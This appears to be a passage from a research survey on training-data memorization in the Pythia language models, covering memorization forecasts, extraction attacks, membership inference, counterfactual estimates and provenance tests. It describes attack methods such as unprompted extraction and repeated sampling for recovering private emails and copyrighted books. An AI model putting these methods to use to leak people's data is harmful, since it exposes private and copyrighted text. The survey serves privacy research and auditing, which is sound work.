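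Biderman and colleagues describe some of the memorization they found as "emergent" or "semi-emergent". In other work on language models, researchers call an ability emergent if large models have it to a degree that curves fitted to smaller models did not predict. Biderman and colleagues apply the word to text that a large model memorizes but whose memorization could not be predicted from the behaviour of smaller models. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect.

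This is a loose use of the word, because the tables show both recall and the total number of memorized sequences rising steadily with the size of the test model. The hard part is predicting which additional sequences a larger model will memorize, and the all-or-nothing test probably makes these additions look more sudden than they are.

Eichin and colleagues found evidence that memorization builds up gradually within a single training run. They followed a small sample of sequences that the final 1B model had memorized. At step 10,000, 7 percent of the way through training, the model already ranked the correct token first in more than 80 percent of cases. The rate for comparable unmemorized sequences was a little over half that. The share of sequences that passed the full 32-token test rose later. Partial matches therefore provide some information about future memorization that is lost when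 only the strict test is used.

### Where to put the sensitive text

If engineers can spend more than about 1 percent of the final run's compute on a test, Biderman and colleagues advise training the smallest model that will use up the budget without training on more tokens than the final model. They also advise putting the sensitive sequences at the beginning of the test model's training data. With a budget of 12 percent, engineers would do a complete 1.4B run instead of the first 12 percent of a 12B run.

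The advice about where to place sensitive text relies on the Poisson result, which suggested that training order hardly affects memorization. The advice helps most when the test run stops early, because a small model that completes its training will have trained on the sensitive text wherever the engineer put it.

Later research has undermined this assumption. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that studies with better methods, including that of Lesci and colleagues, confirmed the original hypothesis that models memorize later data more readily. If an engineer put sensitive text first in the test run but left it scattered through the final run, the test model would have had longer to forget the text, and the test would understate the risk that the final model memorizes it. Using the same order in both runs avoids this problem, and placing the sensitive text early in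 both may also reduce memorization in the final model.

### Replications

Biderman and colleagues repeated the comparison between model sizes in two ways. In one, the models had to reproduce twice as many tokens for a sequence to count as memorized. In the other, both the test models and the 12B model were trained on deduplicated data. The table gives the recall for each.

| Test model | Original test | Twice as many tokens | Deduplicated models |
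|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.197 | 0.140 | 0.218 |
| 160M | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.304 |
| 410M | 0.401 | 0.334 | 0.422 |
| 1B | 0.512 | 0.451 | 0.531 |
| 1.4B | 0.554 | 0.497 | 0.535 |
| 2.8B | 0.658 | 0.611 | 0.675 |
| 6.9B | 0.795 | 0.775 | 0.807 |

The overall pattern is the same, and precision stayed between 0.87 and 0.96. But recall fell at every size when the models had to produce more tokens, and it fell proportionally most for the smallest models. Small models are therefore even worse at predicting which longer passages a large model will memorize, and long passages are likely to be the main concern with copyrighted text.

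Recall was slightly higher with the deduplicated models at every size except 1.4B. The checkpoints of the deduplicated 12B model gave nearly the same results as those of the standard model, with recall rising from 0.523 to 0.920. These results show that near-duplicate documents are not the main reason for the poor forecasts. The replication is limited, though, because the two versions of the Pile share much of their text and the models share their design. Biderman and colleagues hoped that others would repeat the work on entirely different data.

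*LLM360* (2023) did part of this with Amber, a language model released with all its checkpoints and training data. Amber memorized more than 1 percent of its sequences by the same 32-token test, and the sequences memorized at different checkpoints were strongly correlated. Each checkpoint had also memorized the most recent data much more than earlier data, which again suggests that the order of the training data matters.

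A strong correlation is less reassuring for an engineer than it sounds. When memorized sequences are rare, the correlation between two lists is roughly the square root of precision times recall. For the first checkpoint of the 12B model, this gives

$$\sqrt{0.918 \times 0.500} \approx 0.68$$

The checkpoint missed half of the sequences that the final model memorized, despite a correlation of 0.68, which most researchers would call fairly strong. Swapping precision and recall also leaves the correlation unchanged, so it can't show whether a forecast's errors are misses or false alarms.

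### The corrected checkpoint results

In the first public draft of the paper, Biderman and colleagues were much more hopeful about predicting memorization from checkpoints. They reported a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.500 for the 12B model's first checkpoint. In the published version, the precision and recall values are swapped for all six checkpoints. They explain in a correction note that an error in the analysis code had made recall substantially higher in the draft.

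The draft's precision and recall could not have been right for a model that memorizes more as it trains. Recall divided by precision is the number of sequences memorized at the checkpoint divided by the number memorized by the final model. In the draft, this ratio was 1.84 for the early sequences at the first checkpoint, so almost half of the memorized text would have disappeared during training.

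Another table in the draft supported the same mistaken view. It reported that only 0.078 percent of the early sequences that the 12B model had not memorized by the first checkpoint were memorized by the end. The draft concluded that a model memorizes a sequence "right away" or probably not at all. If the early sequences ended up memorized at the overall rate of 1.62 percent, the corrected recall implies a true figure of about 0.8 percent, roughly ten times as high. The published version omits this table.

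The conclusions changed along with the numbers. One of the draft's main findings was that partly trained models reliably indicate what the finished model will memorize, and it advised engineers to train the largest test model their budget allowed for a small number of steps. The published paper reports the opposite, that neither small models nor checkpoints are reliable without a large share of the final compute, and it favours the smallest suitable model for all but very low budgets.

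Biderman, Khan and colleagues still repeat the draft's claim in one passage, writing that the 2023 paper showed checkpoints to be better predictors than smaller, fully trained models. The published paper calls the two "similarly ineffective" once compute is taken into account, and the results in its tables slightly favour the smaller models. In a later passage, they correctly report that the 2023 paper found its methods insufficient.

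### Forecasting since 2023

The original problem is to predict, without training a large model, which specific sequences it will memorize from a dataset in a fixed order. This remains unsolved, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues list it among the field's open problems.

Researchers have had more success predicting totals and averages. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that, in experiments on data without statistical structure, the total amount a transformer can memorize grows in proportion to its number of parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a formula for how well an attacker can tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data. The formula depends on the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of the dataset, and the researchers checked it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

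Lesci and colleagues found that the 410M model predicted well how strongly the 12B model memorizes an average batch and how long the effect lasts. The 70M and 160M models predicted this less well, possibly because their training was unstable. The 410M model's recall for individual sequences was only 0.401, so a model can be useful for predicting average memorization and still miss most of the particular sequences an engineer cares about.

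Eichin and colleagues have the most promising result so far on predicting which individual sequences Pythia memorizes. They combined the loss with gradient measurements and predicted memorization in the 1B model with 90.6 percent accuracy at step 10,000. But they tested only 128 sequences, half of them memorized, and describe the work as a proof of concept because computing these measurements for the whole dataset is infeasible.

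Memorization may be easier to detect early in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually in several passes. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) studied fine-tuning with Pythia models from 1.4B to 12B and several other model families. Short overlaps between a model's output and the training text increased before the model began to reproduce that text word for word, so a developer who monitors these overlaps may be able to stop before the next pass. In Pythia's original training, most text outside the duplicates appeared only once or twice, so there would often be no later pass to skip.

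## Extraction and membership tests checked against the known training data

In an extraction attack, someone tries to make a model output text from its training data. In a membership inference attack, they already have a text and try to work out whether the model trained on it. Checking the result of either attack requires the training data. If a model writes a name and a phone number, they may belong to a real person in the training data or be made up. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is public, so researchers can look up each recovered passage and check each membership guess.

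### Recovery with and without the true beginning

The 32-token test gives the model the true beginning of a training sequence. Attackers who have never seen the training data don't have that beginning, so the test may overstate what they could recover. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls text "discoverable" if the model completes it from its true beginning, and "extractable" if someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it. These names clash with "32-extractable", which describes text that is discoverable in this sense. "Prompted" and "unprompted" recovery are clearer terms, although "unprompted" recovery still starts from a prompt.

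Before this study, the two kinds of test had given very different results. Prompting models with the true beginnings of training sequences suggested that many models memorize about 1 percent of their training text. An attack without those beginnings had confirmed memorization of only about 0.00001 percent of the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI had not released that data, so the attackers searched the web by hand for suspicious outputs and confirmed about 600 sequences. The low figure could mean that models rarely emit memorized text without the right prompt, or that they emit it often but nobody could identify it.

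Nasr and colleagues tested extraction on nine open models with public training data, including four Pythia models. They prompted each model with short random snippets of Wikipedia until it had generated a billion tokens, then searched the output for passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. For the search they used a suffix array, an index of every position in a dataset, sorted by the text that follows. Because the index is sorted, finding a string in a dataset the size of the Pile takes about 40 comparisons.

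The researchers required a match of 50 tokens to rule out coincidence. Apart from quotations, news articles written after the training datasets were complete shared no string longer than 25 tokens with them, so the researchers doubled that length. They also discarded repetitive outputs such as lists of numbers. This filter would have removed many of the sequences that Prashanth and colleagues call reconstructions.

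| Model | Share of generated tokens in copied passages | Distinct 50-token strings | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, standard | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| 6.9B, standard | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

The strings overlap, so a copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 of them. Even so, the attack recovered far more than the earlier one on GPT-2. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the old attacks had mostly worked and that the attackers had been unable to verify the results. (There is a small doubt about the matching. The text of the paper describes a search of each model's own training data, but the table's caption names a nine-terabyte collection that adds three other datasets to the Pile. If they used the larger collection, some matches may be text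 that Pythia never trained on.)

Deduplication didn't reduce unprompted recovery. The deduplicated models emitted about 3 percent more distinct strings than the standard ones, but memorized about a fifth fewer sequences in the prompted counts. The unprompted count includes each string only once, so the difference between the two results supports the view that deduplication mainly removed extra copies of text that the models still memorized.

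The estimated totals in the last column are probably much too low. Nasr and colleagues calculated them with the Good-Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next sample will be new from the number of items that have appeared exactly once so far. In its simplest form, this is

$$P(\text{next is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of items seen once and $n$ is the number of samples. They then simulated further sampling. For GPT-Neo 6B, another model trained on the Pile, the method predicted 3.6 million distinct strings from the first billion tokens. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million. Pythia 1.4B also emitted new memorized strings faster than GPT-Neo 6B at first, then fell behind. A comparison based on a small amount of output can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

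Nasr and colleagues directly compared prompted and unprompted recovery, though only for GPT-Neo 6B, not Pythia. They used 16,647 Pile sequences that earlier researchers had tested using each sequence's true beginning as the prompt.

| | Recovered with the true beginning | Not recovered with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered without it | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not recovered without it | 3,211 | 11,019 |

After several hundred billion tokens of output, the unprompted attack had found about 36 percent of the sequences that the model could complete from their beginnings. It also found 618 that the prompted test had missed, a quarter of everything it recovered, so the prompted test isn't a strict upper limit on what an attacker can extract. The sample is unusual for the Pile, however. The model completed 30 percent of these sequences, compared with the usual 1 percent or so, probably because the sample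 contains many heavily duplicated texts.

### Repeated sampling

Nasr and colleagues suspect that the prompted test missed those 618 sequences because it used greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most likely next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen, using an example from Pythia 12B. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduces the next 36 correctly. It then ranks the true token second, so greedy decoding picks a different one and the text drifts from the original. If the model had picked the true token there, it would have completed the passage without another error.

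Many deployed models choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Hayes and colleagues used top-k sampling with $k = 40$, which restricts the choice to the 40 most probable tokens. With this method, the 12B model produces the whole true continuation 16.2 percent of the time, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

A less likely continuation shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 at 31 of 32 positions. At the other position, it gives the correct token 0.05 and a wrong token 0.60. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token, so the sequence fails the test every time. Under sampling, the probability of the full continuation is

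$$0.95^{31} \times 0.05 \approx 0.01$$

A single attempt will nearly always fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. With 100 attempts, this gives

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An attacker needs 230 attempts for a 90 percent chance of generating the target text at least once. Many attempts may be worthwhile if the attacker can recognize the right answer, for instance by checking whether a credit card number works.

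Researchers can calculate $p$ without generating continuations by running the model once over the true text and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each with Pythia 6.9B, and the results agreed with the calculated probabilities.

They then measured extraction on 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, a collection of corporate email in the Pile, with prompts and continuations of 50 tokens each. Greedy decoding recovered 1.3 percent of the examples from the 2.8B model and 3.07 percent from the 12B model. The maximum rates under sampling were 9.04 and 16.07 percent, but these assume unlimited attempts, so they include continuations that a real attacker would probably never see. Even the greedy rate can be too high for someone who makes only a few attempts. With the 2.8B model,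 it takes more than 17 attempts per email before the number of emails with at least an even chance of being emitted matches the number that greedy decoding recovers.

The choice of test also affects which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaks more of the Enron emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under repeated sampling at every number of attempts. Tests of whether memorized text has been removed have the same problem, because a model that no longer produces a passage under greedy decoding may still produce it under sampling.

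With enough attempts, a model could also produce a text by chance. As a control, Hayes and colleagues tried to generate 10,000 emails from a spam dataset that the 2.8B model had not trained on. The model had at least a 90 percent chance of producing a given email within 500,000 attempts for 0.3 percent of the spam emails, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron emails. This is good evidence that most of the Enron matches come from memorization, although spam and corporate email also differ in other ways that could affect the result.

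### Copyrighted books

A model with a low average extraction rate can still have memorized a particular work almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization of 200 books in 14 models, including Pythia 12B. The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that is part of the Pile. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, and at each point calculated the probability that the model, given 50 tokens of the book, would produce the next 50 exactly. The table shows how much of each of two books is covered by continuations that reach a given probability.

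| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
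| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

All three models trained on Books3, but only Meta's Llama models memorized much of *Harry Potter*. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the whole book almost word for word from a prompt of a few words, though its average extraction rate on random Books3 passages was only about 0.6 percent. Pythia 12B memorized almost none of either book, and what it did memorize may be mostly text that appears in many books, such as copyright notices. The comparison can't isolate the effect of model size, because the Llama models also differ from Pythia in training data and methods.

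Cooper and colleagues count a continuation as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token. To check that models don't reach this level by chance, they tested the Llama models on four books published after the models' training data ended. In the one they describe in detail, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came close. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book from Books3. It could complete only famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible.

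These tests still miss copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all the variants its search can find that differ by a small number of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation 14.3 percent of the time, and adding two near-copies brings the total to 35.8 percent. On Wikipedia text, the method raised the share of extractable sequences for OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. These figures are for other models, but Pythia's 32-token test also misses near-copies.

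### Guessing whether a model trained on a text

In membership inference, an attacker scores a text and guesses that it is a member (part of the training data) if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five such scores on Pythia. They used samples of up to 200 words, taking members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, which EleutherAI had held back from training. They removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training text.

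Loss has an obvious weakness, because a model also predicts simple text well without having trained on it. The other scores try to correct for this. The reference attack subtracts the loss of a second model on the same text:

$$\text{score}(x) = L_{\text{Pythia}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

A low score means that Pythia predicts the text better than the other model does. The compression attack divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard program. Of the remaining two attacks, one compares the text with slightly altered versions of itself, and the other uses only the text's least probable tokens.

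Duan and colleagues mainly report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that an attack rates a randomly chosen member as more like training text than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The table shows three of the attacks on the deduplicated 12B model.

| Source of text | Loss | Reference | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 |
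| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.506 |
| ArXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.521 |
| HackerNews | 0.518 | 0.565 | 0.512 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.481 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.515 |

Outside GitHub, no attack on any of the deduplicated models reached 0.6. Attacks did slightly better on larger models and on models trained on the standard Pile.

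Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the poor results. Pythia trained on a huge amount of text and repeated little of it, so each text had little effect on the model. In support, they show that attacks on other models improved steadily with more passes over the data. They also attacked Pythia's checkpoints, each time using members from the most recent 100 steps. The AUC rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and then fell as the models trained on more data.

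The deduplicated 2.8B model was the exception, with an AUC that stayed near 0.5 throughout. Duan and colleagues could not explain this, but judging by its weights, the model was probably trained on the standard Pile. If so, the "recent" sequences they looked up were not the ones the model had just trained on. All five attacks on GitHub text also worked better on this model than on the deduplicated 12B model, which fits training on data with more duplicates.

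The second reason is that members and non-members share a lot of text. On average, about a third of the seven-word strings in a Wikipedia non-member also appear in the Pile's training set. (The paper later gives this figure as 39.3 percent, the same as its figure for ArXiv, so one of the two is probably a mistake.) But overlap can't explain the differences between sources, because GitHub non-members have the highest overlap, at 76.9 percent, and GitHub was the easiest source to attack. This may be due to the filtering, since removing code that overlaps heavily with the training set would leave mostly unusual files as non-members. The version of the benchmark used in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) has only 268 GitHub non-members, compared with 1,000 for Wikipedia, which is consistent with heavy filtering.

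Shared text also makes it unclear what should count as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced a few tokens in real members with random ones and repeated the loss attack. At a threshold where the attack wrongly labeled 10 percent of ordinary non-members as members, it labeled none of the altered texts as members, even with a single token changed. Someone checking whether a confidential memo had leaked into the training data would get a negative result if their copy differed by one word.

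### Differences in date and wording

Some earlier studies of membership attacks on language models reported AUCs above 0.7, using text from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. Duan and colleagues built a similar test with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. They also tested older non-members that overlapped little with the training set. The results for the deduplicated 12B model depended heavily on the choice of non-members.

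| Wikipedia non-members | Loss | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary articles from the Pile's test set | 0.516 | 0.579 |
| Test-set articles with at most 20% overlap | 0.666 | 0.677 |
| Articles from August 2023 or later | 0.680 | 0.796 |

The model and the attacks are the same in each row. New articles mention events and terms that didn't exist when EleutherAI trained Pythia, so the model predicts them less accurately. An attack can therefore score well by telling old text from new, but it would wrongly label an old article as training data even if the model had never trained on it. Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier studies' exact set-ups, so they don't claim that dates explain all of the earlier success.

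A direct check is to guess membership without using the model. If a classifier can separate members from non-members by their words alone, an attack's high AUC on that data is weak evidence of memorization. *CheckMIABench* (2026) applies this check to a cleaned set of Pile text, with three types of classifier trained on 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members. None could separate the two groups. Existing attacks on Pythia had limited success on the same data, again with GitHub as an exception. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* uses a similar classifier to estimate each text's propensity score, the probability that it is a member given its words. Researchers can use these scores to adjust for differences between the groups when they can't collect better matched text.

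*AttenMIA* (2026) reports much stronger results from an attack that uses the model's attention patterns. On Pythia 1.4B, the attack separated members from non-members almost perfectly for ArXiv papers and mathematics problems, where the attacks in Duan and colleagues' study did little better than guessing. Attention patterns may well contain information that the loss doesn't, but a classifier could also separate the two groups this well by learning some difference in wording between them. The result therefore needs the same check with a model-free classifier before it can overturn the earlier findings.

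### Stronger attacks and larger collections

The weak results could also mean that researchers had been using weak attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this with the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which is too expensive for most attackers. They trained more than 4,000 models with the design of GPT-2 on C4, a large collection of web text. Each reference model trained on a random half of a pool of text, so for any given text, about half of the models had trained on it and half had not. LiRA compares the target model's loss on the text with the losses in these two groups:

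$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(\text{loss on } x \mid \text{trained on } x)}{P(\text{loss on } x \mid \text{not trained on } x)}$$

A ratio above 1 suggests membership. The ratio corrects for simple text much better than a single reference model can, because both groups contain models of the same design trained on the same kind of data.

With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained for one pass on an amount of data suited to their size. Repeating data made the attack more effective, raising the AUC for a 44-million-parameter model from 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset to 0.744 after two passes over half of it. These results come from models other than Pythia, but they suggest that better attacks would improve on the Pythia results without becoming reliable for most individual texts. Hayes and colleagues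 also found that texts from late in training were easier to identify, which makes training order useful for testing where a model came from.

Attackers may do better with many texts at once. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference does work on large language models, but only when the attacker combines the evidence from many documents. The reason is that averaging reduces random variation. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the AUC for collections of $n$ texts is

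$$\text{AUC}_n = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n} \; \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.55 for single texts would become about 0.90 for collections of 100. This could help a publisher find out whether a developer had trained on its archive. But averaging also magnifies any difference in date or style between the archive and the text used for comparison, so a good match matters even more.

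An attacker who can tell that a text was in the training data may still be unable to recover it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members for a 140M-parameter model, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would complete each one from its first 50 tokens. Even for the member easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. They found no correlation between a text's vulnerability to LiRA and its vulnerability to extraction. A model this small, trained once on its data, probably memorized very little word for word, so a correlation could still exist in larger models such as Pythia 12B.

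## Before and after a sequence is seen: estimates from training order

The Likelihood Ratio Attack compares models that trained on a text with models that did not. Researchers need the same comparison to show that a model reproduces a text because it trained on it. A model could correctly complete a Wikipedia article about a small place in Virginia without having trained on it, because many other articles follow the same template. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) argues that earlier extraction studies often confused memorized continuations with sequences that are simply common.

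### Counterfactual memorization

The standard way to separate these cases comes from Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They define a text's counterfactual memorization as the difference that its presence in the training data makes to a model's performance on it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = E[M(x) \mid \text{trained with } x] - E[M(x) \mid \text{trained without } x]$$

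$M(x)$ is the model's performance on text $x$, measured here as the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text. $E$ is the average over many training runs.

For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on different random quarters of the documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. A news item printed entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that training on it raised the share of correct predictions by 65 percentage points. An automated article about stock options scored only 0.04, because the dataset contained near-copies that differed in little more than the company name and some figures. (Scores as high as 0.65 are unlikely in Pythia, because these models went through their data 60 times.)

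A low score means that removing one document would make little difference, though the model may still recite the text. The number of copies therefore affects the two kinds of memorization in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues found that counterfactual memorization falls as the number of copies rises. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that extraction rises with the logarithm of the number of copies and is rare for strings with only a few copies.

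Measuring counterfactual memorization in this way takes a lot of compute, though not quite as much as *A Prior-Aware Metric* suggests. It says that every training sequence needs several baseline models, but the same 400 models can be used for every document. Training 400 copies of Pythia 12B, each once on a quarter of the data, would still take as much compute as 100 full training runs. Lesci and colleagues also object that an average over many runs describes what models of a certain design tend to memorize, rather than what the released Pythia 12B has memorized.

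### The difference-in-differences estimator

Lesci and colleagues estimate counterfactual memorization from the checkpoints of a single training run. They use difference-in-differences, a method from economics that can estimate, for example, the effect of a new law by comparing a region that adopted it with one that didn't. Here, training on a group of sequences takes the place of the law, and the comparison group is text the model never trained on.

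Let $g$ be the period in which the model trains on a group of sequences, and $c$ a later checkpoint or the one at the end of that period. $Y_c(g)$ is a sequence's log-likelihood at checkpoint $c$ if the model trained on it in period $g$, and $Y_c(\infty)$ is its log-likelihood if the model never did. (The log-likelihood is the loss with its sign reversed, summed over the sequence instead of averaged, so a value closer to zero is better.) $G$ is the period in which the model really trained on the sequence, with $G = \infty$ for held-out text. The average effect on the group is

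$$\tau_{g,c} = E[Y_c(g) \mid G = g] - E[Y_c(\infty) \mid G = g]$$

Researchers can measure the first term by running the checkpoint on the sequences, but not the second, which is how the model would have performed on those sequences if it hadn't been trained on them.

The simplest solution is to use the average for held-out text as the second term. This works only if the held-out text is exactly as easy to predict as the training text would have been. Difference-in-differences requires a weaker assumption called parallel trends. Without training on either group, the two groups may have different log-likelihoods, but these must change by the same amount on average:

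$$E[Y_c(\infty) - Y_{g-1}(\infty) \mid G = g] = E[Y_c(\infty) - Y_{g-1}(\infty) \mid G = \infty]$$

The subscript $g-1$ stands for the last checkpoint before period $g$. Rearranging the equation gives the missing term:

$$E[Y_c(\infty) \mid G = g] = E[Y_{g-1}(\infty) \mid G = g] + E[Y_c(\infty) - Y_{g-1}(\infty) \mid G = \infty]$$

In words, the sequences would have started from their own earlier level and then improved by as much as the held-out text did. The earlier level is still hypothetical, because it belongs to a run in which the model never trains on the sequences. A second assumption, no anticipation, removes this problem. Training on a sequence has no effect before it happens, so the hypothetical earlier level equals the measured one. Substituting these terms and replacing the expectations with sample averages gives the estimator:

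$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

An invented example, with log-likelihoods averaged per token, shows the calculation.

| | Checkpoint before | Checkpoint after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text trained on in between | −2.9 | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| Text not trained on | −3.0 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| Estimated effect | | | +0.2 |

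Comparing the first text with itself before and after training would give 0.3, which wrongly includes the model's general improvement. Comparing the two texts at the later checkpoint would also give 0.3, which is too high because the first text was already easier to predict by 0.1. The estimator removes both errors. An effect of 0.2 means the probability of a typical correct token is about 22 percent higher ($e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$) than it would have been without training on the text.

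The method also reduces random error. Some texts are much harder to predict than others, and subtracting each text's earlier score removes most of this variation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a text's scores at the two checkpoints, the variance of the difference-in-differences estimate is $2(1 - \rho)$ times that of the simple comparison. With a correlation of 0.95, the variance is a tenth as large.

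### The assumptions in Pythia's case

EleutherAI shuffled the training documents, so the sequences from any period are close to a random sample of the whole. This is a good reason to expect parallel trends between different parts of the training data, but it doesn't guarantee them between the training data and the comparison group, which comes from the Pile's validation set. Lesci and colleagues studied the deduplicated models, and nobody deduplicated the validation set in the same way. If the validation text has more near-copies in the training data than the training sequences do, the model may improve on it slightly faster, which would make the estimates slightly too low.

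Researchers can test for this with the same checkpoints. Up to step 80,000, the model's predictions should improve in parallel on the validation text and on sequences it trains on only after that step. Alternatively, researchers could use those later sequences as the comparison group for earlier periods, since they come from the same shuffled data.

The no-anticipation assumption is safe for a single pass, even with duplicates in the data, but duplicates change what the result means. If the model has already trained on another copy of a sequence, the earlier score is high, and the estimate covers only the added effect of the new copy. This is why Lesci and colleagues chose the deduplicated models and ended the main analysis before the second pass, where hardly any text is new.

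The estimates are averages over groups of sequences, so an effect of 0.2 could mean that every sequence improved a little or that a few improved a lot. Influence functions could give estimates for individual sequences without retraining, by approximating how a model's weights would change if one sequence were missing. But the approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum of a bowl-shaped loss function. Lesci and colleagues point out that language models typically don't meet this condition, and that the method can't be used partway through training.

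### Effects of size, time and learning rate

Lesci and colleagues sampled 14,300 training sequences, 100 from each stretch of 1,000 steps, and 2,000 validation sequences. They measured each sequence's log-likelihood at the start of training and every 1,000 steps up to step 95,000, for six model sizes from 70M to 12B. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the analysis treats all the sequences in a stretch as if the model had trained on them at the same time. The estimate of the "immediate" effect is therefore an average over sequences the model trained on up to 1,000 steps earlier, and it will miss any effect that fades within a few steps.

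This design produces 4,560 combinations of a training period and a later checkpoint. Testing each one separately at the usual 5 percent level would produce about 228 false positives on average. The researchers instead used a bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the data at random, to calculate confidence intervals that hold for all the combinations together.

Training on a sequence had an immediate effect throughout the first pass. The effect was stronger early in training and roughly followed the learning rate, which rises briefly and then falls along a cosine curve.

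The effect then shrank, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. It was larger and lasted longer in larger models, and the 70M model showed no lasting effect. By step 95,000, the effect of many earlier periods was no longer distinguishable from zero, even in models where it had been clear at first. Memorization was strongest for the most recent periods.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains this recency effect. At a high rate, new text changes the weights a lot and overwrites what the model learned from earlier text, while at a low rate it has less effect but also overwrites less. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every Pythia model followed the same kind of schedule, so text from late in training always had both a lower learning rate and less time to be forgotten. To test this, researchers would need to compare runs in which the learning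 rate stays constant or falls at a different time.

The effect of model size is also less certain because the smaller models were trained with higher learning rates. If high learning rates cause more overwriting, they could account for some of the smaller models' faster forgetting.

### Identifying a model from its training order

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) also detected the effect of training order, using far more data and a different design. (A palimpsest is a page written over an earlier, erased text.) They wanted to help developers prove that someone else's model derives from their own. If a model retains recent text better, its log-likelihoods should be slightly higher for text that came later in training, while a model unconnected to that training run should show no such pattern.

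Their test calculates the rank correlation between the position of each sequence and the model's log-likelihood on it, after subtracting the log-likelihood of an unrelated reference model:

$$\phi = \text{corr}_{\text{rank}}\left(\log \frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)}, \; t_i\right)$$

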